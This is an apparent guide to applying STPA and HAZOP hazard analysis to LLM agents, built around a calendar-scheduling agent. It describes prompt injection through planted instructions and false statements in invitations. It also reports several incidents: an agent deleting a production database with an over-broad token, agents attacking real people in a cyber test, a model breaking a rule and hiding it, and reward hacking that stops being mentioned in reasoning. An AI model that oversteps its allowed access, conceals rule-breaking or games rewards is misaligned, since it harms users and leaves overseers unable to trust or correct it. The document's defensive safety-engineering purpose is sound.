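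### Duration and reading

An agent's loops, standing permissions and background tasks can all go on too long. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) attributes failures partly to agent loops that have no enforced rule for stopping. The calendar agent runs after every calendar edit. If the scaffold counts the agent's own updates as edits, moving one meeting starts another run. A suitable UCA would be "the model continues rescheduling after the clash has gone [H-3]".

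Carlucci and colleagues leave the duration column blank for all seven of their control actions, including executing shell commands, which can start programs that run for days, and changing permissions, which has a lasting effect. Their later loss scenarios do include programs that keep running after the agent is terminated and stored credentials that remain after permissions change.

A blank column may be correct. Leveson and Thomas note that analysts can replace a continuous action with separate "start" and "stop" actions and still cover the same problems, because continuing too long becomes stopping too late. This works only if the control structure includes the stop action. Carlucci and colleagues' table covers failure to reduce excessive permissions, but it has no separate action for stopping a program the agent started. Gu and Zhu avoid some duration problems by making each approval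 valid for one action, whereas ordinary access permissions can usually be used repeatedly.

Read-only calls also need more attention than they would in a conventional system. `list_events` changes nothing in the calendar, but it adds to the model's context, and as Doshi and colleagues observe, a tool's output can influence all the model's later reasoning. Once the call has returned the medical appointment, any later email might reveal it, whereas before the call the model could reveal it only if the user's request had mentioned it. The call can also return an outsider's invitation that contains planted instructions. UCA-2 is therefore in the table even though reading alone discloses nothing to anyone outside the system. The corresponding constraint could require the scaffold to return only the events that overlap.

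### Users and developers in the same table

Analysts also treat people as controllers and examine their actions in the same way. In Carlucci and colleagues' table, 16 of the 22 unsafe control actions belong to the software engineer or the safety oversight team, and 6 belong to the model. For example, the engineer might fail to shut down an agent that no longer responds to chat, or the oversight team might shut it down only after it has produced harmful output.

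The calendar agent's user and developer have at least three actions that matter.

| Action | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User approves a move | When a clash is about to begin [H-3] | When the resulting email will reveal a private detail [H-1] | After someone else has taken the new slot [H-3] | Approval still applies to later moves that the user has not seen [H-3] |
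| User stops the agent | When it is emailing private details [H-1] | When it has moved an event but not told the attendees [H-2] | After the email has gone [H-1] | Empty |
| Developer grants a tool | No tool for reading replies, when attendees may reject the new time [H-2] | Email to any address, when the task requires only attendees [H-1] | Email tool before the recipient check is working [H-1] | Access remains after the agent's job has ended [H-1] |

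Stopping the agent can be hazardous. If the user stops it after `update_event` but before `send_email`, the meeting has moved but Bob still expects it at noon. A safe stop has to either finish the notifications or undo the move.

Constraints on people also need translating into design requirements. A user can't follow the constraint "The user must not approve a move if the email will reveal a private detail" without seeing the email, so the scaffold has to show it before asking for approval. But Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many confirmation requests get used to them and stop paying attention, so this check is best kept for doubtful cases.

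### Recognising poor work

The easiest fault to spot in a UCA is a missing context. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reproduces UCAs that human experts wrote for a car's automatic emergency brakes, including "Braking too long or too short causes a hazard". That would fit any vehicle, and an engineer could not design anything from it. "The system stops braking while the car is still closing on an obstacle" identifies a state that software can test for. A related mistake is to state the result instead of the context. "The model sends an email that causes a privacy breach" does not help anyone recognise the email before the model sends it.

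Some entries are causes written as UCAs. Leveson and Thomas reject "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing" as a context, because a context should describe the true state of the world, not the controller's belief about it. Analysts of language models may be strongly tempted to write "the model hallucinates that Bob is attending the appointment". The proper UCA is that the model sends Bob the details when he is not attending, whatever the reason. In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) begins the search for causes by separating cases in which the controller received correct information about the context from cases in which it did not. An analyst who has written a belief into the UCA may consider only one of these groups.

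A UCA's action or context can also be so broad that the constraint amounts to "do not be unsafe". Inverting Carlucci and colleagues' entry on harmful code gives "the model must not write harmful code", which a developer could have written before the analysis. A narrower UCA is "the model provides code that removes a login check when the task does not concern logins". A reviewer can look for this change, and software can flag any change to the files that handle logins.

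## Finding deviations with HAZOP

A HAZOP of the same calendar agent starts from its data flows instead of its control actions.

### The eleven guide words

*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts the meanings below from the IEC standard. The examples apply them to a `send_email` call that should tell Bob the new time of a meeting.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
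|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing intended happens, and nothing else does either | Bob gets no email |
| More | Too much of a quantity | Bob gets the same email five times |
| Less | Too little of a quantity | Two of Bob's meetings move, but he gets one email |
| As well as | Everything intended happens, plus something extra | The email also mentions the medical appointment |
| Part of | Only some of what was intended happens | The email gives the new time but not the day |
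| Reverse | The logical opposite happens | The email tells Bob the meeting is staying at noon |
| Other than | Something quite different happens instead | The email goes to a different Bob |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | The email arrives at 4 a.m. |
| Late | Too late by the clock | The email arrives after noon, when Bob is already waiting |
| Before | Too soon in the sequence | The email goes out before `update_event` has succeeded |
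| After | Too late in the sequence | The email goes out after the meeting has moved a second time |

The team doesn't need to agree on which guide word fits best. In Guiochet's studies, different guide words often led to the same hazard. He considers this harmless because the aim is to find the hazard.

The team records each credible deviation as a table row, with its node, design intent, causes, consequences, safeguards and recommended action.

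Guiochet argues that no single technique finds every hazard and that a HAZOP depends heavily on which properties the team chooses to examine. He disagrees with the British defence ministry (UK MOD), whose HAZOP guidance claims that guide words "ensure complete coverage of all possible problems". Guiochet's view is easier to defend, because no guide word will be applied to the body of the email if nobody lists it as a property.

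### Guide words for software

Engineers began adapting HAZOP to computers well before language models existed. In 1996 the ministry issued a standard for this, *Hazop Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics*. Around the same time, David Pumfrey at the University of York was developing a variant called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design).

Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, was unsure whether guide words that had evolved over thirty years in chemical plants would suit software. He replaced them with six ways in which a transfer of data can fail:

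- **Omission:** the data does not arrive.
- **Commission:** data arrives when there should be none.
- **Early** and **late:** the data arrives at the wrong time.
- **Detectable value error:** the data is wrong in a way that software could notice, such as a number outside its range.
- **Undetectable value error:** the data is wrong but looks plausible.

At first Pumfrey also refined these prompts for each type of data and each method of communication. For example, some programs share a store that one program updates and others can read at any time. If an update is late, the readers get the previous value, so "late" becomes "old data". A calendar is a store of this kind.

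The refined prompts did badly in a trial on an aircraft subsystem. In two days, a team of five analysed only seven data flows, though they confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had left out. They kept having to revise the table of refined prompts, and afterwards said they would rather have used the six basic ones. They also thought the traditional guide words would have been less relevant and more work. Pumfrey concluded that a guide word mainly serves to start a discussion, and dropped the table.

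His next trial, on a computer-assisted braking system, took two people about 300 hours and covered 73 deviations on nine main data flows. It led him to recommend working backwards from a system's outputs. Software can cause harm only through its outputs, so a flow that feeds only harmless outputs needs little attention. The defence standard recommended starting from the inputs, so analysts must trace every deviation through the system before they know whether it matters.

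Guiochet kept the traditional guide words and gave them specific meanings for messages between a person and a robot. A message has five properties: its place in the sequence, its timing, its sender and receiver, any condition for sending it, and its arguments. "Other than" applied to the receiver means the message goes to the wrong one. "As well as" applied to the arguments means unexpected values accompany the intended ones. These meanings carry over to LLM agents with little change, because a tool call is also a message with a name and arguments.

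Guiochet's figures also suggest that a large number of prompts need not take much work. In studies of three robots, the analysts considered between 676 and 2,196 message deviations but found only 87 to 589 worth interpreting. Each study took one analyst less than half a month, although experts had already helped to build and check the diagrams.

### Eight rows for the calendar agent

Working backwards, as Pumfrey recommends, the team starts with the calls that affect the outside world and then examines the results that feed them. Four nodes are enough for the main hazards, and each needs a design intent:

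- **`send_email` call:** tells every attendee of a moved event its new time, and reveals nothing about any other event.
- **`update_event` call:** moves the event that the user agreed to move, to the agreed time.
- **`update_event` result:** reports whether the calendar has changed.
- **`list_events` result:** gives every event on the calendar, with its current details.

H-1 to H-3 are the same hazards as in the STPA: a leak of private details, an attendee with the wrong time, and a calendar with an unapproved time or a neglected clash.

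| Node and property | Deviation | Possible causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `send_email` call, body | **As well as:** the text also mentions the medical appointment | The model explains why the meeting moved, and the whole calendar is in its context | Colleagues learn of the treatment [H-1] | None | Give the model only the moved event's details when it writes the email |
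| 2. `send_email` call, attendee list | **Part of:** some attendees are missing | The model drops names from a long list | Some people arrive at the old time [H-2] | None | Have the scaffold compare the recipients with the event's attendees |
| 3. `send_email` call, address | **Other than:** the email goes to another Bob | Two contacts share a first name | A stranger learns about the meeting, and the right Bob does not know it has moved [H-1, H-2] | None | Take addresses from the event, not from the user's contacts |
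| 4. `update_event` call, event identifier | **Other than:** the call names a different meeting | Two meetings have similar titles | The wrong meeting moves, and the clash remains [H-3] | The user approves the move, but does not see the identifier | Have the scaffold check the identifier against the approved event |
| 5. `update_event` result, confirmation | **No:** no result arrives | The connection fails after the calendar has changed | The model assumes the move failed and tells nobody [H-2] | None | Read the event back before deciding what to do |
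| 6. `list_events` result, age | **Late:** the details are out of date | The scaffold reuses a saved copy, or Bob's agent has since moved the meeting | The model emails the wrong time or picks an occupied slot [H-2, H-3] | None | Read the calendar again before each change and each email |
| 7. `list_events` result, number of events | **Less:** the list stops after 50 events | The calendar service limits the length of each reply | The model picks a slot that only looks free [H-3] | None | Have the scaffold request the rest of the list |
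| 8. `list_events` result, event descriptions | **As well as:** a description contains instructions to the model | An outsider planted them in an invitation | The model emails the user's appointments to the outsider [H-1] | None | Withhold outsiders' descriptions from the model, and restrict who it can email |

In row 1, the email gives Bob the correct time but also leaks medical information. The guide word "as well as" prompts the team to consider such additions, while "no", "less" and "part of" all concern something missing.

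Row 6 depends on Pumfrey's reading of "late". The team has to ask how old the information is, because `list_events` might answer within a second, and a team that considered only the speed of the reply would find nothing wrong.

Rows 5 to 8 concern tool results. An STPA analyst normally considers faulty results only in the fourth step, when explaining an unsafe control action, whereas a HAZOP team examines them directly. A team that has to consider the number of events as a separate property tends to notice details like the limit of 50 events.

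Pumfrey also recommends recording whether anything could detect a deviation, separately from whether the current design detects it. The scaffold does not yet check for missing attendees, but it could easily do so by comparing two lists. A private detail in free text is much harder to detect, so the action in row 1 keeps it away from the model.

### HILLS: HAZOP for learned components

None of these rows covers the model's internals. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) tried to extend HAZOP to machine-learning components, including how developers train them and how they work internally. Their method, HILLS, divides a system into three levels and applies HAZOP separately to each.

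The case study is an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and steers into it. The vehicle plans its path using the output of YOLO, a neural network that locates objects in images from the vehicle's camera. Qi and colleagues analyse only the perception part, which they divide into eleven nodes.

| Level | Nodes | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| System | User, hardware, data transmission | The camera briefly sends no data, the vehicle takes no action and the current pushes it off course. An acoustic guidance system could act as a backup. |
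| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection, labelling, preprocessing, training settings, deployment, localisation | People label training images wrongly, so the network is less accurate. Developers could check the labels. |
| Inside the model | Feature extraction, object detection | An unsuitable setting in one layer discards information from the image. Developers could choose a different setting. |

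At the lifecycle level, HILLS redefines "more" and "less" as amounts of data, and "part of" as an incomplete definition or setting. It also adds five guide words for the two machine-learning levels:

- **Wrong:** a setting or data value is wrong.
- **Invalid:** a value or data flow is invalid, and may conflict with other components.
- **Incomplete:** a data value is incomplete.
- **Perturbed:** an attacker has altered the data.
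- **Incapable:** some of the data cannot be labelled.

"Perturbed" is the most useful addition for agents, because it makes the team consider an attacker at every node. "Wrong" and "incomplete" largely repeat "other than" and "part of", and Pumfrey's engineers wanted fewer prompts.

Faults at the two machine-learning levels can cause harm only by affecting the system level, so Qi and colleagues call them latent hazards. They suggest linking hazards across levels when they share a guide word, such as "no" in "no action" by the vehicle and "no localisation" by the network. They acknowledge that this works only if experts choose the same word for the same problem. They also sketch a probabilistic model of the links, but its numbers are illustrative.

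The case study shows that HILLS can produce plausible rows for a neural network. It does not test whether HILLS finds more hazards than an ordinary HAZOP, or whether the fixes work.

The level inside the model is the hardest to apply to an LLM agent. A vision network has blocks with recognisable jobs, such as extracting features, so a team can state the intent of each. Nobody can write a similar list for the parts of a large language model, and a developer who rents the model from another company can't inspect its layers or training data. Qi and colleagues let a team stop before the innermost level if it has already found and mitigated every hazard. For the calendar agent, most of the useful actions are in the scaffold.

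### The missing HAZOP of an LLM agent

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published HAZOP of an LLM agent. Among the closest work, *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP as one of many risk-management strategies for systems built on LLMs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with other methods, namely simulations, observational data, comparisons with baselines, deliberate attacks and capability tests. One failure mode it describes is poor communication between agents, including lost information and endless conversational loops. A HAZOP team would find the lost information with the guide word "part of" and the endless loops with "more".

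Researchers have also used LLMs to carry out HAZOPs on industrial plants, where the model is the analyst rather than the system being analysed. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios the models produced were valid.

No published trial has applied HAZOP to LLM agents, partly because people who bring safety engineering to advanced AI have tended to choose STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) presents STPA as filling gaps left by older methods, including HAZOP. Without a trial, the case against using HAZOP on agents rests on argument.

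### The objection from design intent

Carlucci and colleagues considered HAZOP for their coding agent but chose STPA and two related methods instead, because HAZOP assumes "well-defined process nodes with clear design intent rather than adversarial dynamics".

The point about adversaries is only partly right, because the ordinary guide word "as well as" leads to the attack in row 8. HILLS also adds a guide word specifically for attacks. But a HAZOP row pairs a deviation with a safeguard, and an attacker blocked by that safeguard will try something else. If the scaffold withholds event descriptions, for example, the attacker can put the instructions in the event's title. The team would therefore have to review the node again after adding each safeguard.

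The objection about design intent is more serious, because every row depends on an intent. The best reply is that a team can state the intents of a narrow agent. Each of the calendar agent's four intents fits in a sentence and is precise enough to produce deviations. Intents are even easier to state for a fixed workflow, because the developer has already decided what each step receives and produces.

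The design intent doesn't have to be written down in advance either. In Pumfrey's first trial, engineers applied SHARD to changes in a warship's gun control system that had been in service for more than ten years and had few records explaining its original design. The engineers had no apparent difficulty using the guide words to ask how the system was supposed to work. Most of the actions they recorded were questions for colleagues, and these questions had answers because the system had a fixed job.

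### Testing the reply on an open-ended request

Suppose the user asks the calendar agent to "make Thursday easier for me". The agent can move meetings, shorten them or ask colleagues to excuse the user, and the request doesn't specify which.

The team can apply the same guide words to the `update_event` call. "No" suggests that the model changes nothing, but this may be right if Thursday is already light. "More" suggests that it moves too many meetings, and "other than" suggests that it moves the wrong one, but nobody has said how many meetings should move or which ones. Each guide word produces a question about the user's wishes, not a deviation.

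The guide words still work on the tool results. Whatever the user wants, the list of events should be complete and up to date, and a confirmation should arrive if the calendar has changed. An open-ended request therefore leaves the intent in place at the nodes that carry data back to the model, but unfortunately removes it from the nodes that carry the model's decisions, which are where an agent differs most from ordinary software.

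*ARGOS* (2026) describes the same problem in robots. It criticises methods that start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", because a robot that follows open-ended instructions creates new behaviours as it works. This criticism also applies in part to STPA because, although the list of tools is fixed, a call could be unsafe in contexts that are not fixed in advance.

Analysts can recover some of the intent by stating conditions that should hold for any request. Guiochet does this for a robot that helps patients to stand up. One condition is that the battery has enough charge to complete the movement and then help the patient sit down again. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the robot starts with too little charge. The patient may fall when the robot stops halfway.

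For the calendar agent, a condition might be "the user has agreed to every change". Applying "part of" gives a possible deviation in which the user agreed to the day but not the time. Applying "other than" gives one in which the scaffold records an agreement when there was none, perhaps because the user said "sounds good" in answer to a different question. These findings are useful, but the analyst has to choose the conditions first, and HAZOP offers little help with that. In STPA, the analyst derives the conditions from the losses and hazards identified in the first step.

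A developer could also make the agent propose a plan before acting. Once the user approves "move the budget meeting to Friday at 10 a.m. and leave the rest", each later call has a precise intent that the scaffold can check it against. However, the plan exists only while the agent is running, so a HAZOP before deployment could examine the planning and approval steps but not the plan.

### When every flow is as intended

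A clear intent can still be unsafe. Suppose the developer specifies that the email should "tell attendees about the change and explain the reason". The model then writes to Bob that the meeting is moving to 3 p.m. because of the user's appointment at a clinic. The email has the correct recipient and time, and it gives the reason as specified. `list_events` also worked as intended when it returned the appointment's title.

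This is the same medical leak as in row 1, but now the team has no deviation to record. The team found the leak with the guide word "as well as" only because the earlier intent ruled out revealing other events.

A possible remedy is to compare the system's behavior with what people expect of it instead of what its designers intended. Menon and Rainer (2025) propose such a version of HAZOP in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, where "as well as" means that the system does something in addition to what the user expects. The user expects the agent to move a meeting, not to discuss a medical appointment with colleagues, so the leak counts as a deviation again.

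Menon and Rainer have reported results from only one small workshop, in which five people studied an assistive robot. The participants did not have time to use every guide word, but they identified hazards that are missing from standard lists, such as the robot eroding a user's confidence. They thought they would not have found some of the hazards without the method, but the workshop had no comparison group to check this.

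Expectations can also conflict. Bob may expect an explanation when someone moves a meeting at short notice, while the user expects the agent to keep the reason private. The team then has to decide whose expectation the email should meet and write that into the design intent.

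## Explaining an unsafe action when the model cannot be inspected

Both methods have produced lists of what the calendar agent might do wrong. To prevent these mistakes, an analyst also has to work out why they would happen, which is the fourth step of STPA.

### Four places to look for a cause

Thomas sorts the possible explanations for a UCA by where the fault lies. In UCA-10, the model emails an attendee the wrong time. For example, it might tell Bob that his 4 p.m. meeting is at 3 p.m.

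| Location of the fault | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Controller | `list_events` correctly shows 4 p.m., but the model writes 3 p.m. |
| Feedback | `list_events` returns a saved copy of the calendar that shows 3 p.m. |
| Carrying out the action | The model writes 4 p.m., but the scaffold converts it to the wrong time zone before sending |
| Controlled process | The model sends nothing, but the mail server releases an old draft that says 3 p.m. |

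In the last two rows, the model does nothing unsafe, but Bob still gets the wrong time. STPA includes such cases because a safe command can still lead to harm if something alters it on the way.

The model's opacity affects only the scenarios in the first row, which require an explanation of its behaviour. Engineers can investigate the other three rows by examining ordinary software. The medical leak belongs in the first row because `list_events` returned correct details and the model still put them in the email.

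Thomas adds a third part, interpretation, to the controller's process model and control algorithm. Interpretation is how the controller uses feedback to update its process model. His example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose legs vibrated strongly enough as they unfolded to trigger the touchdown signal. The computer updated its process model to "on the ground" and disabled the thruster while the spacecraft was still in the air. The sensor had worked as specified. An engineer can check every step of this explanation against a specification or a line of code.

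### Where an LLM agent's process model lies

A language model has no separate component for each of Thomas's three parts. The same weights interpret the text, supply background knowledge and choose the next tool call. What the calendar agent takes to be true comes from three places:

- **Trained weights** supply general expectations, such as that colleagues can usually see each other's calendars.
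- **The context** supplies the facts of this run, such as the user's request and the list of events.
- **Stored memory** supplies notes from earlier runs, such as "Bob prefers afternoons", which the scaffold copies into the context when they seem relevant.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) define an AI controller's process model as its understanding from training and fine-tuning. For an agent, this definition covers only what the weights encode. It leaves out the time of Bob's meeting, which was never in the training data and reached the model only through a tool's output.

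The developer can log most of what happens outside the model. All text passes through the scaffold, which can save every context, tool call and result, the date and source of each memory note, and the model version. A company that owns the weights can save those too, but saving them does not make them easier to interpret.

After an accident, such a log often shows which row of the table applies. If it shows that `list_events` returned 4 p.m. and the model wrote 3 p.m., the fault was in the controller, though we can still only guess why the model wrote 3 p.m.

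### How the process model can be wrong

Thomas derives the flaws in a process model from the four types of unsafe control action. Feedback may never arrive, so the controller keeps its default assumption. Feedback may also be wrong, arrive at the wrong time, or stop too soon. An agent that reads text from outsiders can also receive feedback that someone has planted. The table gives a calendar example of each.

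| Flaw | What the model wrongly takes to be true | What the log shows | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | Colleagues can already see the appointment, so mentioning it reveals nothing | No information about who can see it | Return each event's visibility with its details |
| Feedback missing | Bob has accepted the new time | No reply, because the agent has no tool for reading one | Add the tool |
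| Feedback misread | A meeting marked "tentative" is certain to happen | The word "tentative", then an email that ignores it | Put the status in a separate field and test how the model uses it |
| Feedback out of date | Bob is away on Thursdays | A memory note from last spring | Give each note an expiry date |
| Feedback stopped too soon | The user does not mind people knowing the reason | An early request for discretion, which the scaffold later trimmed to save space | Keep the user's restrictions in every context |
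| Feedback planted | The user has agreed to share the calendar with all guests | A sentence in an outsider's invitation | Accept permissions only from the user |

A wrong default is the hardest of these to find because there is no faulty message for the analyst to notice. The analyst has to realise that the model needs information about who can see the appointment and that the context does not contain it.

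The attack in the HAZOP table used instructions, but the planted sentence in the last row is a false statement of fact, so a filter that looks for commands would let it through. The problem can get worse if the model saves the statement as a note, because later runs will contain the note without the invitation it came from. This is one reason to record sources.

Everything in the second column of the table is conjecture. In the "tentative" example, the model might have misread the word or read it correctly and given it too little weight, and the log would look the same in either case.

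### A checklist of AI-specific causes

Analysts who run out of ideas for causes can use a checklist. Barrett and colleagues compiled one by going round the control loop and asking how an advanced AI could make each part inadequate. Their table works back from a hazard to a control action, a type of causal factor and finally the characteristic of AI behind it. These are some of the causes they discuss:

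| Part of the loop | Characteristics of AI | Example of a resulting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human controller's control algorithm | Dependence on the AI, and the AI's greater speed | People see that they should switch the system off, but the business relies on it |
| Human controller's process model | Hidden goals, unknown capabilities, changes after updates | People think testing has shown the AI to be safe, but it behaved well only because it recognised the tests |
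| Controlled process, which contains the AI | Agency, deception, awareness of its situation | The AI follows commands only when they suit its own goals |
| Actuators and sensors | Inscrutability, autonomy | The AI manipulates the login system so that a genuine command appears to come from an impostor |

In the checklist, the controller is always a person, and the AI is part of what that person controls. Barrett and colleagues exclude automated AI controllers. For the calendar agent, the checklist therefore helps explain what the user and the developer do. For example, a developer might switch to a new version of the model but keep relying on privacy tests of the old one. To explain why the model sends a bad email, an analyst would have to treat the model as the controller and write new entries.

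Barrett and colleagues tried the checklist on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags bomb threats. In one scenario, a person adds a keyword to the agent's instructions. The model's response to the change is hard to predict, so accuracy falls across the board, and the person's understanding of the agent becomes out of date. They found the method straightforward to apply and many of the rows relevant, but they were testing their own checklist on a system they had invented. They call the table preliminary and say that no hazard analysis method can guarantee to find everything.

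They also suggest that practitioners use its entries as "guidewords", a term from HAZOP. STPA's fourth step covers where in the control loop to look for causes but includes few prompts about AI, so STPA users have started to write their own.

### Tracing causes back into training

If the cause lies in the weights, the analyst might look for it in the process that produced them. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong et al., 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two covered development as well as operation, according to the summary table, and none looked inside the learned component.

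DeepSTPA extends STPA with two sets of control loops. One covers data preparation, training and evaluation, with the developers as controllers, and the other covers the layers of the neural network. DeepSTPA also subdivides the "provided" type of unsafe control action with the prompts "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which are four of the five guide words that HILLS added to HAZOP.

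The published example is an automatic emergency brake whose network learned by trial and error in simulation. During training, a reward function scores each action, and the network learns to choose actions that score well. An ordinary STPA finds that the brake might not send the correct signal. DeepSTPA adds "incomplete reward function design" as an unsafe action by the developer. If the developer leaves a secondary goal out of the reward function, the function does not reward the network for meeting that goal, and the car may later brake badly even though every part works as built.

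This kind of explanation is also useful for agents. A company might train a model on scheduling tasks and reward it for resolving conflicts without penalising it for revealing private details. The fault would then lie in the reward, and better feedback from the calendar would not fix it.

The entries about layers are less convincing. In one, a setting in an image-processing layer is too large, so the layer extracts too little information. This is a cause rather than a UCA, because it describes a design choice without giving a context in which that choice becomes dangerous. Qi and colleagues then list causes including "the model's generalisation ability is inadequate", which would fit almost any learned system.

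The DeepSTPA paper rates its own method as comprehensive at identifying hazards and causes, and ordinary STPA as partial. It also rates DeepSTPA's cost and difficulty as high and STPA's as low. These ratings were made without counting hazards or bringing in other analysts. Both DeepSTPA and HILLS are hard to apply to a rented model, because the developer controls only the choice of model, the instructions and the tests it must pass before use.

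### The deleted production database

A real accident at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, shows how much of an explanation depends on the model's assumptions. It happened on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder described the events in a public post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026).

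Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that Crane had created to manage web domains. It used the token to send Railway a deletion command, which Railway's software carried out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database. Crane says the incident took nine seconds and also deleted the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

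PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt newer bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token's access, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the product did not make clear which to choose. They agree that the token used here gave access to the entire account.

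The only evidence of what the agent assumed is its own explanation, which Crane asked for afterwards and quotes in full. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the volume was shared with production or read Railway's documentation. Landymore, reporting for Futurism, notes how heavily Crane's account relies on this explanation. A log could confirm what the agent failed to check, but not the guess itself, because the model wrote about the guess after the event, when Crane asked what had gone wrong.

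An STPA analyst would write the UCA as "the agent deletes a volume when the volume holds production data". The search for causes then turns up three controllers that acted on a mistaken assumption:

| Controller | Action | Assumption | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Deletes the volume | The deletion will affect only staging | The agent's explanation afterwards |
| Crane | Leaves the token where the agent can read it | The token can only manage domains | Crane's own account |
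| Railway | Executes deletions at once | Whoever sends the command knows what it will do | Abdelwahab's account of how scripts and people used the service |

The evidence is better for the two human controllers' assumptions than for the one that made headlines. Crane can say what PocketOS believed about the token, and writes that the company would never have stored it if it had known what the token could do.

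A HAZOP team would instead examine the data and credentials that passed between the parts.

| Node and design intent | Deviation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Token: authorises changes to web domains | **More:** it authorises every operation on the account | Issue a narrower token |
| Deletion command: removes a volume that the user wants removed | **Other than:** it names a production volume | Require approval from a person outside the agent's control |
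| Execution: removes the volume once any mistake has come to light | **Early:** it removes the volume immediately | Delay deletion so that the user can undo it |
| Backups: survive the loss of the volume | **No:** there is no usable backup after the deletion | Store backups elsewhere |

These rows do not cover what the agent assumed, but they lead to most of the repairs. Railway now delays all deletions through this route by 48 hours, as its website already did, and also delays the deletion of backups. It plans to make the scope of each token clearer. Chen and colleagues similarly attribute the accident to an over-privileged credential and the lack of a human confirmation step.

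STPA's extra column suggests one more fix, telling the agent what it is about to delete. Railway could return "this volume serves production" before accepting a deletion. The company now also gives agents written guidance on what an environment is and what to check first, which in effect corrects the agent's process model through its context.

Both analyses benefit from hindsight. Before the accident, a HAZOP team would probably not have had a node for deleting volumes, because nobody intended the agent to do that. The team would more likely have noticed the token, provided that someone on it knew how Railway's tokens worked. An STPA analyst would have had one broad control action, "run a command", which covered deletion along with many other commands.

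### False belief or bad decision rule

The agent's explanation mixes two faults. The agent believed something false, and it took a destructive action based on a guess. These faults need different repairs, because better information corrects a false belief but doesn't fix a controller that would act the same way even if it knew the facts.

One way to tell a false belief from a faulty decision rule is to ask whether the action would have been acceptable if the belief had been true. Even if the deletion had affected only staging, the agent would still have destroyed a volume that nobody had asked it to delete, so its decision rule was faulty whatever it believed. The calendar leak could have either cause. If the model wrongly assumed that Bob could already see the appointment, the cause was a false belief, because the email would have revealed nothing had the assumption been true. But the decision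 rule was faulty if the model would have mentioned the appointment to anyone.

The instructions were also weaker than Crane's account suggests. The rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive "git commands", meaning commands to the system that stores versions of code. Deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command, although a sensible reader would extend the rule to cover it. An STPA analyst should record this gap because the developer can close it.

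If the model is still available, an analyst can also change what it is told. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in a cybersecurity test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. At first it was unclear whether a false belief was the cause. According to AISI's technical paper, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes reasoning in which the model judged a website probably genuine but seems to have treated the people on it as part of the test.

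If that mistake had caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. This suggests that the model's decision rule caused the attacks.

The experiment does not settle the matter, because a model can receive a statement without acting as though it were true. Anthropic, which developed the model, found both kinds of fault in its own investigation. One was "biased reasoning", in which the model disregarded or misinterpreted evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. A model with the first fault might discount the correction too, so the experiment may have changed the feedback without changing the process model. It did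 show that a warning in the context was not an adequate safeguard.

*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a case with less doubt about what the model believed, involving an agent built from an official Google tutorial. When a tool returned an unexpected response, the model's written reasoning included both the rule it had been given and a way to comply by refusing. The model then broke the rule and concealed this from the user. More accurate information about the rule would not have helped, assuming the written reasoning reflects what the model believed.

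### Whether written reasoning reveals the process model

Many models generate intermediate reasoning text before they act, and a scaffold can log it if the model's provider makes it available. If this text were a faithful record of how the model arrived at an action, an analyst could use it to identify the assumptions behind that action, and STPA's fourth step would be much easier.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns the model a high score without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

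According to the longer safety report, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent over the same run. An analyst who counted only mentions of hacking in the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. The report also describes a comparable run in which the penalty could not reach the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop. The original run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

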